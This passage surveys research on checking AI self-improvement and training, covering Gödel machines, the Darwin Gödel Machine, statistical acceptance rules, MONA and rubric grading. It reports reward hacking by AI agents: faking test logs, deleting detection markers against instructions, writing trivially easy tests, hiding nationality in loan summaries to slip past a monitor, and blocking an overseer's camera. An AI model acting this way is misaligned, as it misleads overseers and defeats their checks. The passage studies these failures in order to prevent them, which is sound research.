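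Breaking solutions into smaller parts may prevent some of them from being rejected. In a mathematical example by Zhang and colleagues, a reviewer can meet the targets for both kinds of error by making five small random checks of a matrix multiplication, but not by redoing the whole calculation with the same effort. Zhang and colleagues assume how difficult each task is for a person. In their model, a claim is rejected if the reviewer's effort runs out before it is resolved, so a translator that writes long proofs may have correct answers rejected because they take too long to check.

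Kim and Lee note in their proof that when the solver is wrong, a translator that keeps its answer has to produce an argument for a false answer. The verifier then has to catch the error in an argument written to persuade it.

### A machine that changes only after a proof

Other designs require an agent to justify an action before taking it. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes an extreme case, a program that can rewrite any part of its own code, but only after proving that the rewrite is worthwhile.

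The program starts with a formal description of its hardware, its goal and the known facts about its surroundings. One part works on the task while another searches for proofs. To change its code, the program must prove that changing now has a higher expected value than keeping the current code, which includes the option of continuing to search. It therefore won't adopt a small improvement if waiting for a larger one would be better. The change may replace the proof searcher itself.

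This gives very strong assurance if the formal description is right. But Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that any consistent set of rules rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. Schmidhuber accepts that even a machine with unlimited computing power must therefore ignore some real improvements. A realistic machine must also ignore any improvement whose proof would take too much time or memory.

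He argues that these limits shouldn't worry anyone, because if no proof exists then "humans cannot do much either." This seems hasty, since people often adopt useful changes without proof by trying them and measuring what happens. The machine also needs a proof to change its code but not to leave it alone, so by default it keeps its existing program over improvements that are hard to prove.

### Tests in place of proofs

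In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) replace the proof with tests. They consider proof impossible in practice for a modern AI agent, because the effect of a change depends on details that nobody can describe formally. For example, a new tool for running tests might help one language model and hinder another.

The system starts with a simple coding agent. In each of 80 rounds, it picks an agent from an archive, and that agent studies its own failures, proposes a feature and edits its own code. The new version then attempts a set of programming tasks. The language model inside the agent stays the same, so only the surrounding software improves.

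The agents' share of tasks solved rose from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench, which uses real software problems, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages. The agents gave themselves better editing tools and learned to make several attempts and choose the best. Probably no one could have proved beforehand that these changes would help.

The archive keeps every new version that runs and can still edit code, even if it scores badly, though higher-scoring versions are more likely to produce the next generation. Keeping the low scorers mattered because the best SWE-bench agent descended from two versions that had scored worse than their parents. A system that always built on its latest version did less well. *Huxley-Gödel Machine* likewise reports a mismatch between an agent's test score and its potential for further improvement, and uses the scores of an agent's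 descendants to guide the search. Even a test can therefore be too strict if it rejects every change that doesn't pass immediately.

Giving up proof also makes cheating easier. Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine* describes an agent that wrote a fake log of its code passing tests it had never run. The agent later treated the log as real. The researchers then rewarded agents for not inventing tool results. In some cases, an agent got a perfect score by removing the markers they used to detect invented results, although they had told it not to.

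The researchers caught this because they had a record of every change. A proof checker would have rejected a fake log, but a valid proof can still prove the wrong statement, as happens when a claim is mistranslated into formal language.

### How much evidence is enough?

Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, propose a standard between proof and ordinary testing. The system compares the current version with the proposed one on fresh test cases and adopts the change only if the improvement is statistically convincing. It also keeps a budget for mistakes. If δ is the acceptable chance of ever adopting a change that doesn't help, one way to spend it is to give test number k an error chance of

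δ/[k × (k + 1)]

With δ at 5%, the first test gets 2.5%, the second about 0.8% and the third about 0.4%. The total stays within 5% however many tests follow. The guarantee holds only for the performance measure the tests use.

Small improvements are expensive to confirm. For one simple test, the researchers show that it is enough to have more cases than

(2/μ²) × (√ln(1/α) + √ln(1/β))²

where μ is the true improvement, α is the error chance given to the test and β is the acceptable chance of missing the improvement. With α at 2.5% and β at 20%, an improvement of 10 percentage points needs about 2,000 cases, while one of 2 points needs about 51,000. A system with a limited testing budget may therefore reject many small but real improvements.

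| System | What a change needs | Improvements it may miss | Assurance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gödel machine | A proof that changing now is better than waiting | Any that it can't prove | Certain, if the formal description is right |
| Statistical Gödel Machine | Strong evidence from fresh tests | Those too small for the available data | A limit on the chance of ever adopting a change that doesn't help |
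| Darwin Gödel Machine | Code that runs and can still edit code | Those whose first version breaks the agent | No guarantee for any change, only test scores |

A strict standard does not always reduce progress. Gao, Qi and Cui (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees*, compared several rules for when agents should adopt a change, using question-answering and programming tasks. When agents adopted any change that raised their test score, 45.6% of the adopted changes made them worse. Under the paper's own, stricter rule, only 2.8% did, and the average final improvement was the highest of all the methods.

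One rule for adopting changes limits the expected share of adopted changes that do unacceptable harm, rather than the chance of making even one mistake. It can also allow small losses and require less evidence for changes that look promising. Agents using it therefore avoided most bad changes and rejected fewer good ones than under stricter statistical rules.

### Rewarding steps that an overseer can foresee

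Proofs and tests determine whether an agent may adopt a change. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study, instead describes a way to change what an agent learns to do. The goal is to stop it from learning plans that earn a high reward in ways its developers never intended, even if nobody can detect the problem.

Ordinary reinforcement learning rewards a step for everything that follows from it. If an early step makes cheating possible later, the eventual reward reinforces that early step as well. MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", rewards each step using only

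immediate reward + overseer's approval

The overseer bases approval on how useful the step seems likely to be later, without seeing what actually happens. An agent can still learn a long plan, but only if each step looks worthwhile to the overseer in advance.

The researchers tested MONA in three settings:

- A language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. Ordinary training taught it to write very easy tests, so its programs passed them but did badly on proper tests. With MONA, its measured reward was lower but its programs were better.
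- A language model summarised a loan application without mentioning nationality, then decided from the summary alone. Nationality perfectly predicted the "right" decision in the invented data. Ordinary training taught the model to hide nationality in the tone of the summary. With MONA, changing the applicant's nationality didn't affect its performance.
- An agent in a simple grid world had to push one box into a hole while a camera watched. Ordinary training taught it to block the camera and push in two boxes. With MONA, it pushed in one.

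The loan experiment shows that a check on the written reasons can miss bias. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality, and the ordinary model's summaries passed, even though the model described the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one.

Models trained with MONA earned less measured reward in the two language-model settings, but part of the reward they missed would have come from cheating. In the loan task, the model did about as well as possible without using nationality. These experiments therefore provide little evidence about how much useful performance MONA loses when surprising plans are good.

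Good approval may be hard to provide. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) replaced perfect approval in the grid world with approval learned from examples. The best agent never cheated but did the intended task only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% in the original results. Heath trained it for only 1,536 steps, while the original used about a million, so the low figure is probably due more to short training than to MONA. The lack of cheating is also weak evidence of safety, because an agent that can barely do the task has little chance to cheat at it.

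### Good moves that look like mistakes

In 2016, DeepMind's AlphaGo played a move against the Go champion Lee Sedol that baffled experts but turned out to be brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues say such a move would be difficult, if not impossible, to learn with MONA, because no overseer would have foreseen its value.

The table uses invented values to show why.

| Step | True value | Reward measured afterwards | Value the overseer foresees |
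|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Surprising but good | 9 | 9 | 2 |
| Cheating | −20 | 10 | 1 |

Ordinary training teaches the model to cheat, because cheating has the highest measured reward. MONA teaches it to take the routine step, which is actually worth 4 points less than the surprising step but 25 points more than cheating. In Go, the rules define winning exactly, so there is no cheating to prevent and MONA only loses the benefit of surprising steps. In a task such as running a business, the measured reward is much easier to manipulate, so giving up that benefit may well be worthwhile.

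The overseer can reward the surprising step without having thought of it, as long as they see its value when the agent proposes it. The agent can explain the step first, and if the explanation raised the foreseen value from 2 to 7, the agent would learn the step after all. Whether it learns a good but unusual action therefore depends partly on how easily someone can put the reasons for it into words. But an agent can also learn to give persuasive reasons for a single bad step, and MONA does nothing to prevent this.

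The overseer could also ask a research team or a prediction market to judge the step. They might recognise more good steps, but traders might also notice that a loan summary hides the applicant's nationality and correctly predict that the summary will get a high reward.

Letting the overseer see how things turn out can also bring back cheating. When the researchers based approval in the loan task on the decisions that an unchanging copy of the model made from each summary, the hidden use of nationality returned. As approval depends more on results, the agent can learn more good strategies that the overseer didn't foresee, but also more ways to cheat. The researchers thought MONA unnecessary for the systems of early 2025 and proposed it for much more capable ones.

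### Does training on gradable work neglect the rest?

Developers now train models on many tasks that software can grade, such as writing programs that must pass tests and solving math problems with known answers. This is usually called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Although the model doesn't have to give reasons, this training selects for checkable work much as a justification requirement does, because a task without a grader provides no reward.

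Rewarding only checkable work might improve gradable skills faster than others, or it might make other skills worse. The second outcome would be more serious, and it can happen within a single task. In the OpenAI experiment, training graded only the final answer, and the solutions became less readable. In the MONA experiment, the programs did well on the model's own easy tests but badly on proper ones.

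Skills can also carry over from graded tasks to others. Zhang, Hu and colleagues let an agent improve itself using only Python tasks, and it far outperformed the original agent in languages it hadn't practised. Compared with an agent that had practised on all the languages, it did slightly better on Python and worse on the others.

Performance carried over better from SWE-bench to Polyglot than in the other direction. The agent developed on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, close to the 30.7% scored by the agent developed on Polyglot. But the Polyglot agent scored only 24.5% on SWE-bench, compared with 50.0% for the SWE-bench agent. Polyglot tasks mostly involve writing one file from scratch, so they may offer little practice at changing a large existing program. These results are only indirect evidence of how training a model affects its work on tasks that software can't grade, because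 software grades both benchmarks and the underlying model never changed.

#### Grading with a rubric

A developer can train a model on work that has no single right answer, such as medical advice or essays, by writing a rubric, a list of criteria that another model uses to grade each response. The reward might be the number of criteria met, perhaps with more weight on the important ones.

Someone has to put a rubric's criteria into words, and they may leave out something that matters. Suppose a rubric for a letter to a patient gives one point each for naming the diagnosis, listing the side effects, giving a follow-up date and staying under 300 words. An experienced doctor might use 60 words to reassure a frightened patient. If those words push the letter over the limit, it loses a point for what may be its most useful paragraph. Training on thousands of letters scored this way would teach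 the model to leave the reassurance out.

Somebody who notices this can correct it in the rubric, for example by adding a point for responding to the patient's worries. A rubric works best when its writers can describe good work almost completely, and worst when they recognise good work but can't say what makes it good.

The grading model can also make mistakes that training exploits. Kirchner and colleagues tested a simple version of this problem by rewarding a prover only for convincing the verifier, whether or not its answer was right. They trained it until its accuracy fell below 20%, by which point it was mostly writing convincing wrong solutions. Retraining the verifier on these solutions generally made it harder to fool, and some medium-sized verifiers eventually withstood all 8,000 steps of prover training. A detailed rubric gives a grader more guidance than a single score, but developers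 still need to check the grader against answers written to exploit it.

#### Progress on work that is hard to score

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reports in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) that models are improving on hard-to-score tasks too. This would be surprising if training on gradable work were making models worse at everything else, so it is some evidence against a severe tilt toward such work.

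The finding doesn't show whether progress on work that is hard to score is as fast as on gradable work or much slower, because that progress is hard to measure precisely.

It is also unclear why models are improving at such work. Skills learned on graded tasks may carry over, but better initial training and feedback from people may help too. A developer could separate these explanations by training two copies of a model with the same budget, one only on automatically graded tasks and the other on a mixture of graded and other tasks. Experts could then compare the copies' work on tasks that are hard to grade, without knowing which copy produced it or having to fill in a rubric.
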